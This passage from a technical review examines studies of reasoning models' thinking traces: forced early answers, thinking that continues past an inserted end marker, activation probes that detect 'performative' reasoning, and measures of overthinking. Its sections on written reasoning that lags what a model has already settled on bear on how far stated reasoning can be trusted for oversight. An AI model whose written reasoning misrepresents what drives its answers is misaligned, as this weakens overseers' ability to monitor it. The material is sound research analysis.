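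If so, some of the "10% cuts" are a tenth of a trace that never reached its end. A limit would also affect the stopping rule that Wang and Zhu propose, which stops the main trace and returns the majority answer once enough of the eight continuations agree. One version raised the larger model's accuracy from 82% to 86%. They credit this to stopping before the model overwrites a correct answer, but some of the gain may come from cases where the continuations finished and the original run was cut off. A limit can't explain all of the rule's corrections, though. In the 29 cases where the rule corrected the smaller model, Wang and Zhu checked the full run and found that it had reached the right answer first and then replaced it.

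The rule is meant to save waiting time by running the eight continuations in parallel, but Wang and Zhu estimate that it uses 3.6 to 5 times as many tokens in total as a single run on MATH-500. Both the time saving and the token estimate look optimistic. If a continuation from the 10% cut is as long as the rest of the original trace, it takes about as long as letting the original finish, and eight of them use nearly eight times the tokens.

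### Thinking that continues after the end marker

A forced answer can overstate what the model had worked out if the experimenter closes the trace and then lets the model write a full response. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied what models write after an inserted end-of-think marker. They used two early-exit methods to choose where to insert it: DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, and Dynasor, which stops when successive trial answers agree. They then checked whether the model wrote a second end-of-think marker, which suggests that it was still reasoning after the first. The table gives the share of outputs that contained a second marker, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and another mathematics competition.

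| Model | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The rates for the two 14-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of ten or more, so size alone doesn't explain them. Training may explain the difference, but the study did not test that.

Koh and colleagues call this "spurious termination", and they have good evidence that the text before the second marker is more thinking and not just a wordy response. No second marker appeared when the model had ended its trace by itself. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500, second markers were rare when the early exit removed less than a fifth of the thinking, but appeared in about 40% of outputs when it removed more than nine tenths. The text before the second marker also tended to be longer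 when the exit had removed more thinking (correlation 0.67). On AIME, with DEER, the text before the second marker had a median length of 4,674 tokens and contained 22 instances of "Wait", while the text after it had a median length of 463 tokens and contained none.

An experimenter who counts only the tokens before the inserted marker will attribute an answer to a short trace when it took much more reasoning. The same mistake overstates token savings. DEER cut QwQ-32B's average thinking by 44%, from 4,868 to 2,707 tokens, but the average response grew from 636 to 2,282 tokens, so the total fell by only 9%.

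To find out why the marker sometimes fails, Koh and colleagues changed how strongly the model attends to it. When a model computes its next token, it gives every earlier token a weight and draws more information from those with larger weights. It computes these weights by exponentiating a score for each token and scaling the results to add up to 1. Koh and colleagues added a constant α to the inserted marker's score while the model wrote its response. Setting α = 4 multiplies the marker's weight relative to any other token by e⁴, or about 55.

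In the 14-billion-parameter distilled model with DEER, this boost reduced the share of outputs with a second marker from 16.3% to 3.8% and cut the average response from 1,252 tokens to 667. Giving the same boost to the start-of-think marker, or to a token ten places before the end marker, had no clear effect of this kind. Boosting the token just before the end marker made the problem worse. The result therefore seems to depend on the end marker itself, and weak attention to it is probably part of the cause.

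Overall accuracy in that test rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%, but among outputs that originally had a second marker it fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH-500 and from 84.1% to 68.2% on GSM8K. The extra reasoning had been making up for some of what the early exit removed. For a forced-answer test, this matters more than the wasted tokens, because some of those correct answers weren't yet available when the thinking was cut.

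Attention explains less of QwQ-32B's behavior. The same method (with α = 2) only reduced the rate from 33.9% to 28.0%. Even when QwQ-32B skipped the thinking trace, it wrote a second marker in 60.3% of outputs, while the other models almost never did. Koh and colleagues suspect that it learned this habit in training.

Simple changes to the text worked about as well as changing the attention. Adding a phrase before the marker to announce the answer cut the distilled model's rate to 0.1%, and adding a second marker straight after the first cut it to 4.4%. Forbidding the model to write another marker made the rate zero by construction, but the average response grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%, so counting second markers can miss continued thinking.

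### Interrupting a model and telling it to hurry

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, found the same kind of leakage without relying on a second marker. They stopped Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Magistral-Small-1.2 at points between 10% and 90% of their traces. In one condition they inserted only the end-of-think marker, and in the other they also inserted the opening of the required answer format. Accuracy generally rose with later cuts, but on AIME and on programming problems, early cuts sometimes produced responses up to ten times as long as normal.

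Adding the answer format shortened the responses to mathematics problems and lowered accuracy, which suggests that the longer responses had contained useful reasoning. The format made little difference in programming, because the models kept reasoning in code comments. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes gave its answer first and reasoned afterwards, which wasted tokens but can't have helped with the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that people who plot accuracy against thinking tokens usually assume that responses are short and roughly constant in length, and so underestimate the computation behind the early answers.

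Wu and colleagues also asked the models to answer faster, without closing the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems, but it fell by up to 30% on AIME and programming problems. Up to 80% of that loss came from runs in which the model ended its thinking almost at once. They call this "panic" and define it as closing the trace after using less than 1% of the remaining context, the space the model has left to write in. Qwen3-8B did this in only 3.8% of AIME runs after an interruption at the 30% point, but in 13.1% when the original prompt had also asked for very brief reasoning steps. Magistral's output barely changed in length, and a request 90% of the way through sometimes made the models write more.

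An answer the model gives after being asked to hurry is a poor substitute for a forced one, because the request changes how the model thinks from then on. The size of that change depends on the model and on when the request is made, and the experimenter can't separate the change from what the model had already worked out.

### What a sound test needs

A test should limit the length of the response, or at least report it. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, opening an answer box straight after the end-of-think marker cut the distilled model's average response from 1,252 tokens to 136, while accuracy went from 73.3% to 74.2%. In programming tasks, the model can move its reasoning into code comments, so the test has to limit tokens as well as set a format. But a very tight limit brings back the first problem, since the model may not have room for a last subtraction. Testing several limits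 would show how much each answer depends on extra work in the response.

Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter method that leaves the model no room to reason further. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) closed the trace and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer letter. On completed traces, the most likely letter matched the model's normal answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases. This validates the method at the end of a trace, where the demand for an answer is least abrupt, but doesn't show that it works in the middle. They also checked the letter probabilities by letting the model write out an answer from the same cuts.

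An experiment needs several wordings of the demand for an answer, because a single wording can do as badly as the one that scored 5% with Qwen3-32B. For a Qwen3 model, one of them should be the developers' own stopping sentence. Wording also mattered when Wu and colleagues inserted corrections to a problem partway through the thinking. The models' reasoning often expressed doubt about the correction and continued with the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that the correction really came from the user, removed this difficulty on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only reduced it on AIME and programming. If different wordings give different answers at the same cut, the best-performing wording is the best guide to what was available at that point, provided that its response is no longer than the others'.

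The accuracy of forced answers also needs to be compared with the model's accuracy without any thinking. Carlon and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without thinking on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. It scored 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, close to the 76.8% it reached with complete traces. Without the baseline, a reader might credit the first 512 tokens with the whole 60%, when they added less than ten points. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) calls for the same baseline in experiments that corrupt a trace, because if a model can answer from the question alone, an answer that stays the same after the corruption doesn't show whether the trace matters.

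Carlon and colleagues also replaced the trace with one from a different question, which lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 17.8 points. So the forced answers did draw on the content of the original trace. But random tokens lowered accuracy less than the wrong trace did, so part of the 17.8-point drop came from misleading text rather than the loss of useful text.

Free continuations from the same cut are a useful comparison if the experimenter also runs attempts from scratch, with the same number of samples and the same token limit. Without those attempts, a high success rate may show only that the problem is easy for the model. The length of each continuation also matters. If the baker's trace stops at "168 rolls" and the model needs only "minus 95 is 73" to finish, the solution was nearly complete at the cut, even if the forced answer is 168. If the continuation multiplies 14 by 12 again and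 works through the whole problem, its success provides very little evidence about the text before the cut.

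## Does the model know its answer before it writes it?

Forcing an answer interrupts the model, and the wording of the interruption affects the result. Researchers who have a model's weights can avoid this by examining its activations while it thinks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, compared this approach with forced answers and with what a reader could infer from the text alone. They call thinking "performative" when the model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In a shorter account, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, they explain that the word describes this mismatch and doesn't imply deception.

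### Three readings of one trace

Boppana and colleagues studied the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used questions from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU in which reviewers marked the faulty questions. MMLU mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. At many points in each finished trace, they made three predictions of the letter the model would eventually choose, whether or not that letter was correct.

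One prediction came from a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The researchers collected activations from thousands of traces, labelled each trace with the letter of the model's final answer, and trained the probe to predict that letter. They then tested it on new questions. If the probe predicts those answers well, the activations must contain information about the answer.

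The simplest kind of probe uses the activations at a single token. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, it was right only 32% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%. A probe that pools all the tokens so far was right 88% of the time. If h₁, ..., hₜ are the activations at those tokens, such a probe in simplified form computes

z = Σ aᵢhᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ),

and predicts the letter from z. Training adjusts q so that informative tokens get large weights. Pooling probably helps because the model doesn't carry its answer along at every token. The activations at a "the" in mid-sentence may serve mainly to produce the next word, and a single-token probe has nothing else to go on. A pooling probe can draw on whichever earlier tokens hold the information, including those of the question.

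The second prediction was a forced answer. For R1, the researchers closed the trace, opened an answer field and allowed only one token, so the model couldn't reason further in its response. For the third prediction, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the letter the reasoning model seemed to favour, or "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. The researchers instructed it not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The other two methods therefore have an advantage, since they always pick a letter and will sometimes be right by luck.

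### Performativity as a difference in slopes

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the very start of the trace, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues put a number on this by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace. They took the slopes at every 5% of the trace and averaged the difference:

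performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|.

They did the same with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

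If the probe's accuracy climbs from 80% to 100% over a trace and the reader's from 40% to 100%, their average slopes are 0.2 and 0.6, with position measured from 0 to 1. The score is the difference, 0.4. This equals the probe's initial lead, as it always does when the two curves end at the same accuracy. But a probe that stayed 40 points ahead throughout would score zero, even though the text left out just as much. A score near zero therefore means only that the gap hardly changed. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's probe and forced answers did have some lead.

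The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose score on GPQA-Diamond is more than half its score on MMLU-Redux.

As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels. It scored 28%, and they conclude that their real probe reads out information instead of solving the questions itself. This control is weak because random labels on one set of questions carry no information about another set, so even a probe capable of solving the questions would have failed. The forced answers are better evidence, since they show the same pattern without a trained classifier.

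### Model size and second thoughts

Probes could decode the answers of larger models earlier in the trace. Averaged over the whole trace, probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 to 73% for the 32-billion one, and was 88% for the full R1. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models can recall more of the answers, while smaller ones have to work them out. That seems right, although the full R1 also differs from the distilled models in how it was trained. GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the small models, so model sizes could not be compared in this way on harder questions.

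If thinking is sometimes for show, the "wait" moments might be too. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to label each step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They then picked out the R1 traces in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that (215 of 522 on MMLU-Redux). These traces had 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

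A ratio of about two to one doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence. The comparison group also includes every trace where confidence didn't stay high throughout, and in some of those it may have stayed low.

Reconsiderations didn't reliably coincide with changes in confidence either. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, they were about twice as likely after a jump in the probe's confidence, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the size of jump and the number of steps considered. Frequent reconsiderations are a sign of uncertainty in the trace as a whole, but a single "wait", like the "but" that Scalena and colleagues counted, is poor evidence that the answer is in doubt at that moment.

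### Stopping when the probe is confident

The abstract also gives token savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Goodfire reports that stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident, and taking the probe's letter as the answer, saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% of tokens with no loss of accuracy.

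Stopping the traces early reduced accuracy more on the benchmark where the thinking was more "performative". The loss is small, and the probe may have been wrong about some traces. But some of the discarded thinking may have been correcting answers that the probe already rated as nearly certain.

### A different measure, on nine models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open-weight models, three of them distilled R1 models, on seven benchmarks. They used the "logit lens", which takes activations from earlier layers and turns them into next-token probabilities using the model's own last step. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having arrived at the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. On average, the two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps.

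This measure is looser than the one in *Reasoning Theater* because it tracks the correct answer instead of the model's own choice and counts a bare mention as arrival. A trace that lists all the options has therefore "arrived" as soon as it lists them, where Gemini would have output "N/A". The 61.9% agreement is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since two unrelated labels that are each "yes" half the time would agree on 50% of steps.

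Some of the variation looks like a measurement artifact. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was about 90% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but 19% for the 14-billion-parameter version. There is no obvious reason why only the middle-sized model would settle on its answers at such different times.

Li and colleagues call 58% of the mismatches they detected "confabulated", meaning that the two labels disagree while the answer's probability hardly moves. They interpret these steps as text the model keeps writing after it has committed to an answer. But in 85% of them, the probability had not locked onto the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. Many could be the reverse case, in which the text already contains the answer but the answer's probability is still below 0.3.

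Their interventions are better evidence. Replacing the text of purely "confabulated" steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This second result only compares cut traces with each other, so it doesn't show that the thinking after the cut was useless.

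### Does a decodable answer mean the rest is for show?

A probe may detect the name a model is about to write rather than a decision about the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. They had Qwen3.5-4B reason about puzzles with several named candidates. At the token before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the next name was right 97% of the time, while a probe trained on the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. This is a serious worry for the logit lens, which is built to predict the next token.

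It is less of a worry for *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B MMLU questions with thinking on and used a probe that pooled the whole trace so far, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, the task and the probe all changed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which change reversed the result.

Information can also be present in the activations without determining what the model does. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that probes could recover the carried digits in addition problems from a model's activations, but swapping in activations from a problem with the opposite carry produced the predicted sum in at most 12.5% of cases. The swapping method may be at fault, since the model could store carries in a form the swap didn't capture.

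Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried a similar test on answers to yes-or-no questions in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning began, then pushed the activations in the probe's "yes" or "no" direction. This often flipped the answer in five ordinary chat models. It made almost no difference in the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, even on spotting anachronisms, the one task where the probe worked well. On that task, the probe could detect an early answer, but that answer seems to have had little effect on the final one. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models rely more on the written thinking, though they accept that their method may be too weak to control such models.

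Tool use gave the opposite result. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict, before two small reasoning models (Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B) had written any thinking, whether they would call a tool. Pushing the activations at the strongest setting reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Pushing in an unrelated direction reversed none. The written thinking often justified the new decision. In one case, a model was asked to play a song but had no tool for playing music, and it set the volume to 100 after justifying that call in its thinking.

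This shows that the direction the probe found can influence the decision, but not that the decision was fixed beforehand, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote. Without pushing, the probe's prediction before the thinking matched its prediction at the end just over 80% of the time, so some decisions probably changed along the way.

A model that strongly favours an answer may still be checking it. In one example from *Reasoning Theater*, R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code prints. It first favoured option B, which would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in B rose to 90%. At step 38 the model noticed the difference between the versions and changed its answer. If it had found nothing wrong, the same check would have looked like theater. The group of 215 confident traces has this problem because a trace qualifies only if the probe's confidence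 never drops, which excludes any check that lowers it. Goodfire acknowledges that continuing to think while confident can be rational if accuracy is all that matters.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, separate three questions that the word "performative" tends to conflate: whether the model keeps writing after the answer is recoverable, whether the stated reasoning supports the answer, and whether the written steps caused it. A proof can continue long after its answer is recoverable and still be valid. Probes and forced answers show only when the answer became recoverable.

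With four options, a lucky guess can also easily make an answer seem recoverable too early. Parekh and Goyal place commitment at the first cut where the forced answer is correct and label every later step performative. If a model guessed blindly and independently at five cuts, it would hit the correct letter at least once with probability 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%. Real forced answers aren't independent, but one lucky guess is still enough to place commitment too early. Boppana and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging accuracy at each point of the trace, where luck contributes no more than 25%.

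### The reply from harder questions

The strongest support for *Reasoning Theater* comes from comparing its two benchmarks, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. Both have four options per question, and Boppana and colleagues used the same forced-answer method, the same reader and the same probe on both, though they had trained the probe only on MMLU-Redux. If lucky guesses or a cautious reader explained R1's score of 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, R1 should also have scored high on GPQA-Diamond, but it scored only 0.012.

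The probe was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, averaging 68% for R1, so it could have missed some early answers. But the forced answers gave almost the same score, 0.010. Even so, R1's final answer on these questions was sometimes predictable from the start of its thinking. At that point, at least one of the two methods matched the final letter about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses.

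The comparison suggests that R1's answer becomes available early for facts it can recall and later for problems it has to work through. It can't show that the thinking on easy questions does nothing, because the curves would look the same whether R1 checked its answer and confirmed it or only repeated it.

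## How much thinking is wasted or harmful once the answer is settled?

After a model has reached the right answer, further thinking can be redundant or can lead it to a wrong answer. To distinguish these cases, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, make the model answer after every step of a trace and find the first correct answer. They call the thinking after that step "verbose" overthinking if the final answer is also correct and "harmful" overthinking if it is wrong.

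Thinking after the convergence point can only be redundant, so any harm happens earlier. In the baker's problem, a model might reach the right answer, 73, then wrongly change 168 to 158 and converge on 63, giving that answer at every later cut.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In December 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues published the first detailed study of overthinking in models like o1, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. It wrote 901 tokens containing 13 solutions, all of which gave 5. The first took 39 tokens. In later ones, the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

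To measure the waste, they defined outcome efficiency over N questions:

ξ = (1/N) Σ σᵢ · T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ.

Tᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote for question i, and T̂ᵢ is the number it had written when it first gave a correct answer. σᵢ is 1 if any of its solutions was correct and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3, the efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH-500 it was 52% for QwQ and 51% for DeepSeek-R1, and on a set of elementary-school word problems it was 42% for QwQ and 46% for R1. The models wrote more solutions for easier problems. R1 averaged 4.6 on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.9 on the two hardest.

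When a correct answer appeared anywhere in the output, the first solution was already correct in over 92% of cases. This figure leaves out questions where the model never found the right answer, but includes those where it found the right answer and then abandoned it. The formula also counts abandoned answers, because σᵢ is 1 even if the final answer is wrong, so it can't separate redundant thinking from harmful thinking. A low score can also mean that the model fails many questions. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, writes one solution and stops, so its 75% score on MATH-500 was just its accuracy.

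Very easy questions give a cleaner measure of redundancy. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 422 questions that four small ordinary models had each answered correctly every time. Those models used 42 tokens on average, and the 28 reasoning models wrote 13.8 times as much. DeepSeek-R1 used 646 tokens per question and got everything right, so nearly all of that extra text was redundant. Some small reasoning models did worse than the ordinary ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 scored 81%, and in one example a model reached the right answer and then lost it through excessive checking.

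### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Cutting a trace short shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped thinking sooner, which counting solutions in the text can't show. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, using MATH-500 and the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1. They kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace and added a sentence in the model's voice saying that it had enough information to answer. Of the problems it had originally solved, the model still solved over 90% with 75% of the trace, about three quarters with 50%, and nearly half with 25%.

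In the paper's main results, the model solves 460 of the 500 MATH-500 problems (92%). Cutting every trace in half would lose about 115 of those correct answers, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that the later steps contribute little to correctness.

Some wrong answers became right when the trace was cut, and this happened more often with earlier cuts. This is the experiment's best sign of harmful thinking, but even if halving the traces had corrected all 40 wrong answers, the model would still have solved about 75 fewer problems than with the full traces, a drop of 15 percentage points.

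Some of the corrections may also have causes other than harmful thinking. The model samples its answers at random, so a second attempt will sometimes succeed where the first failed, whatever the length of the trace. The fair comparison is with fresh full-length attempts at the same problems. As in Wang and Zhu's study, cutting may also have let the model finish some answers before it hit the token limit (16,000 here).

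Some of the later thinking seems unnecessary. Han, Huang and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of full and truncated traces and rewarded short correct ones. Its MATH-500 outputs became 28% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

### Measuring redundancy and loss together

The most thorough measurements come from Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They tested gpt-oss-20b, two Qwen3 models and three distilled R1 models on 963 questions from AIME, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each model wrote 16 traces per question, for a total of 92,448. Guan and colleagues cut each trace about every 256 tokens, always at a blank line, and sampled 16 answers at each cut to estimate how likely the model was to be right at that point.

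Let L(k) be the number of thinking tokens kept at cut k, and P(k) the share of the 16 answers that are correct. The last cut, n, keeps the whole trace. The best point, k\*, is the earliest cut at which P(k) reaches its highest value. The two measures are

overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k\*)/L(n),

accuracy degradation = P(k\*) − P(n).

The overthinking ratio is the share of the thinking that comes after the best point, and accuracy degradation is how much accuracy falls from there to the end. Suppose a model writes an 8,000-token trace and gives these answers:

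| Tokens kept | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 16 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

The highest count is 14, and the model first reaches it at 4,000 tokens. The overthinking ratio is 1 − 4,000/8,000, or 50%. The accuracy degradation is 14/16 − 13/16, or 6.25 percentage points.

The table below gives the averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
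|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| All four | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

MATH-500 had the most redundancy and the least loss, while GPQA-Diamond had by far the greatest loss. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, a higher overthinking ratio went with a slightly smaller loss (correlation −0.33). Most steps late in a trace left accuracy unchanged. As the trace went on, a growing share of the steps that did change accuracy lowered it.

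Thinking was still very useful overall. Average accuracy was 36% with no thinking and 72% with the whole trace.

The method pushes the overthinking ratio up when a trace gives no correct answer at any cut. Every cut then ties for the highest accuracy, and the method counts the earliest one, with no thinking at all, as the best point. The trace therefore gets an overthinking ratio of 100%. That thinking can reasonably be called wasted, but it didn't come after the model had settled on a right answer.

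The other feature is that each response could run to 4,096 tokens, which is longer than the average MATH-500 trace of 3,678. A model whose thinking was cut off early could therefore have finished solving the problem in its response, which Koh and colleagues found some models do. The 78.8% for MATH-500 may partly measure thinking that moved from the trace to the response.

### How luck inflates the loss

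In the example above, the 6.25-point loss comes from a single answer out of 16. Suppose the model's real chance of answering correctly was 14 in 16 at each of the last three cuts, so that the later thinking did no harm. The number of correct answers would still vary by chance. The highest of the three counts would average about 15 and the last would average 14, so the measured loss would average about 6.6 points. With ten cuts instead of three, it would average nearly 11 points. Accuracy degradation can never be negative, because the highest value is at least as high as the last one. Chance errors therefore don't cancel out when they are averaged over many traces.

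Guan and colleagues checked how much this matters by recalculating both measures with fewer answers per cut.

| Answers per cut | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 points |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 points |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 points |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

The overthinking ratio is higher with fewer answers because a perfect score is easier to get by chance. A model that is right 80% of the time at an early cut will get all four answers right 41% of the time, but all 16 right only 3% of the time.

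Both measures are still falling at 16 answers, so the true values are probably lower. Guan and colleagues accept that 16 answers may not be enough to find the true best point. Accuracy degradation closely follows a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, as sampling noise usually is. A rough extrapolation puts the loss with unlimited answers at about 7 points, which suggests most of the measured loss is not sampling noise.

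The reported 95% interval for the loss is 8.36 to 9.72 points. It reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions and traces but keeps the sampled answers fixed, so it doesn't account for this inflation.

Guessing can also inflate the measured loss on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options. A model that guesses blindly at the start will be right in about 4 of 16 answers. If it then consistently gives a wrong option, the trace shows a loss of at least 25 points, even though its early correct answers were luck. About 37% of the full traces on this benchmark ended in a wrong answer. If all of them had started with a blind guess, guessing alone would account for 9 of the 17 points. LiveCodeBench is better evidence of real harm, since a model can hardly guess a working program.

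Caldarella and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to lucky guesses, because they forced the model to answer once at each step and counted a trace as harmful if any of those answers was right and the final one was wrong. Qwen3 scored 55.8% on GPQA with its full traces, and would have scored 77.9% if each trace had stopped at its first correct answer. Traces averaged 125 steps, which gave the model many chances to guess correctly.

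They reply that luck should produce more harm on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, but they found the opposite. In tests on questions with images, a model ended with a wrong answer on 24% of the open questions it had solved at some point, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones. This is a fair point, though the two kinds of question may also have differed in difficulty.

On AIME 2025, where guessing is almost useless, stopping at the first correct answer would have raised Qwen3's accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%. That would be strong evidence that continued thinking does harm, but the figures may come from as few as 12 problems. All of the Qwen3 accuracies on AIME are multiples of one twelfth, and a single attempt at each of the 30 problems could not produce them.

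Thinking past a right answer can certainly do harm. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) examined by hand 80 cases in which a distilled R1 model had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it, although the experimenters were controlling how long it thought.

### What perfect stopping could achieve

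Guan and colleagues also used their measurements to work out how well a system could do if it always stopped at the best time. They compared three strategies. In routing, the system decides for each question whether the model should think fully or not at all. With a fixed budget, it sets one token cap per question for all 16 traces. In early exit, it chooses a separate stopping point for each trace. For each strategy, they calculated the highest average accuracy possible at each average number of thinking tokens.

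| Ideal strategy | Thinking tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Fixed budget | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | about 81% |

The accuracy to match was 72.3%. The order of the strategies follows from their definitions, because a more flexible strategy can never do worse. Routing is a fixed budget restricted to either zero or a very large value, and a fixed budget is one way of setting a stopping point for each trace. The measured gaps between the strategies are large. Almost all of the possible gain in accuracy comes from adjusting how long the model thinks, rather than from deciding only whether it thinks.

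No real system can reach these ideals, because it would need to know the correct answers and the part of the trace that comes after the stopping point. The calculation checks how many of the 16 answers were right at every cut and then picks the best cut. Knowing the correct answers also lets the ideal strategies skip thinking on questions that the model would get wrong however long it thought. This saves many tokens without lowering accuracy, but a real system can't be sure which questions those are.

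Luck also inflates the ideal results. The 81% for early exit is the accuracy of full thinking plus the 9.03-point loss, so if the true loss is nearer 7 points, the ideal is nearer 79%. The token counts also leave out the responses, which may be longer when thinking is stopped early. Guan and colleagues tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of their ideals.

Saving tokens can conflict with preventing harm. On questions with images, Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the thinking as soon as the answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row. This cut the average trace from 17 steps to 5, but the share of traces that reached a right answer and ended on a wrong one rose from 10% to 14%. Some models switch from a right answer to a wrong one and back, so stopping early can leave them with the wrong one.

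### Why checks that change nothing can still be useful

Most checking confirms what the model has already written. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), between 85% and 95% of rechecks changed neither an intermediate result nor the final answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every point in a trace where the reasoning model stated a possible final answer. Across eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, over 90% of the passages between consecutive answers kept the same answer or restated a correct one in another form. Usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

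These percentages are a poor measure of how useful checking is. If a model's first answer is right 94% of the time, a perfect check would confirm 94% of answers and correct the other 6%, but the model can't identify that 6% without checking.

Counting the errors that remain when the checking is removed is more informative. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first possible answer and stopped Qwen3-8B there. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the error rate rose by about a quarter. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the number of errors more than doubled. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

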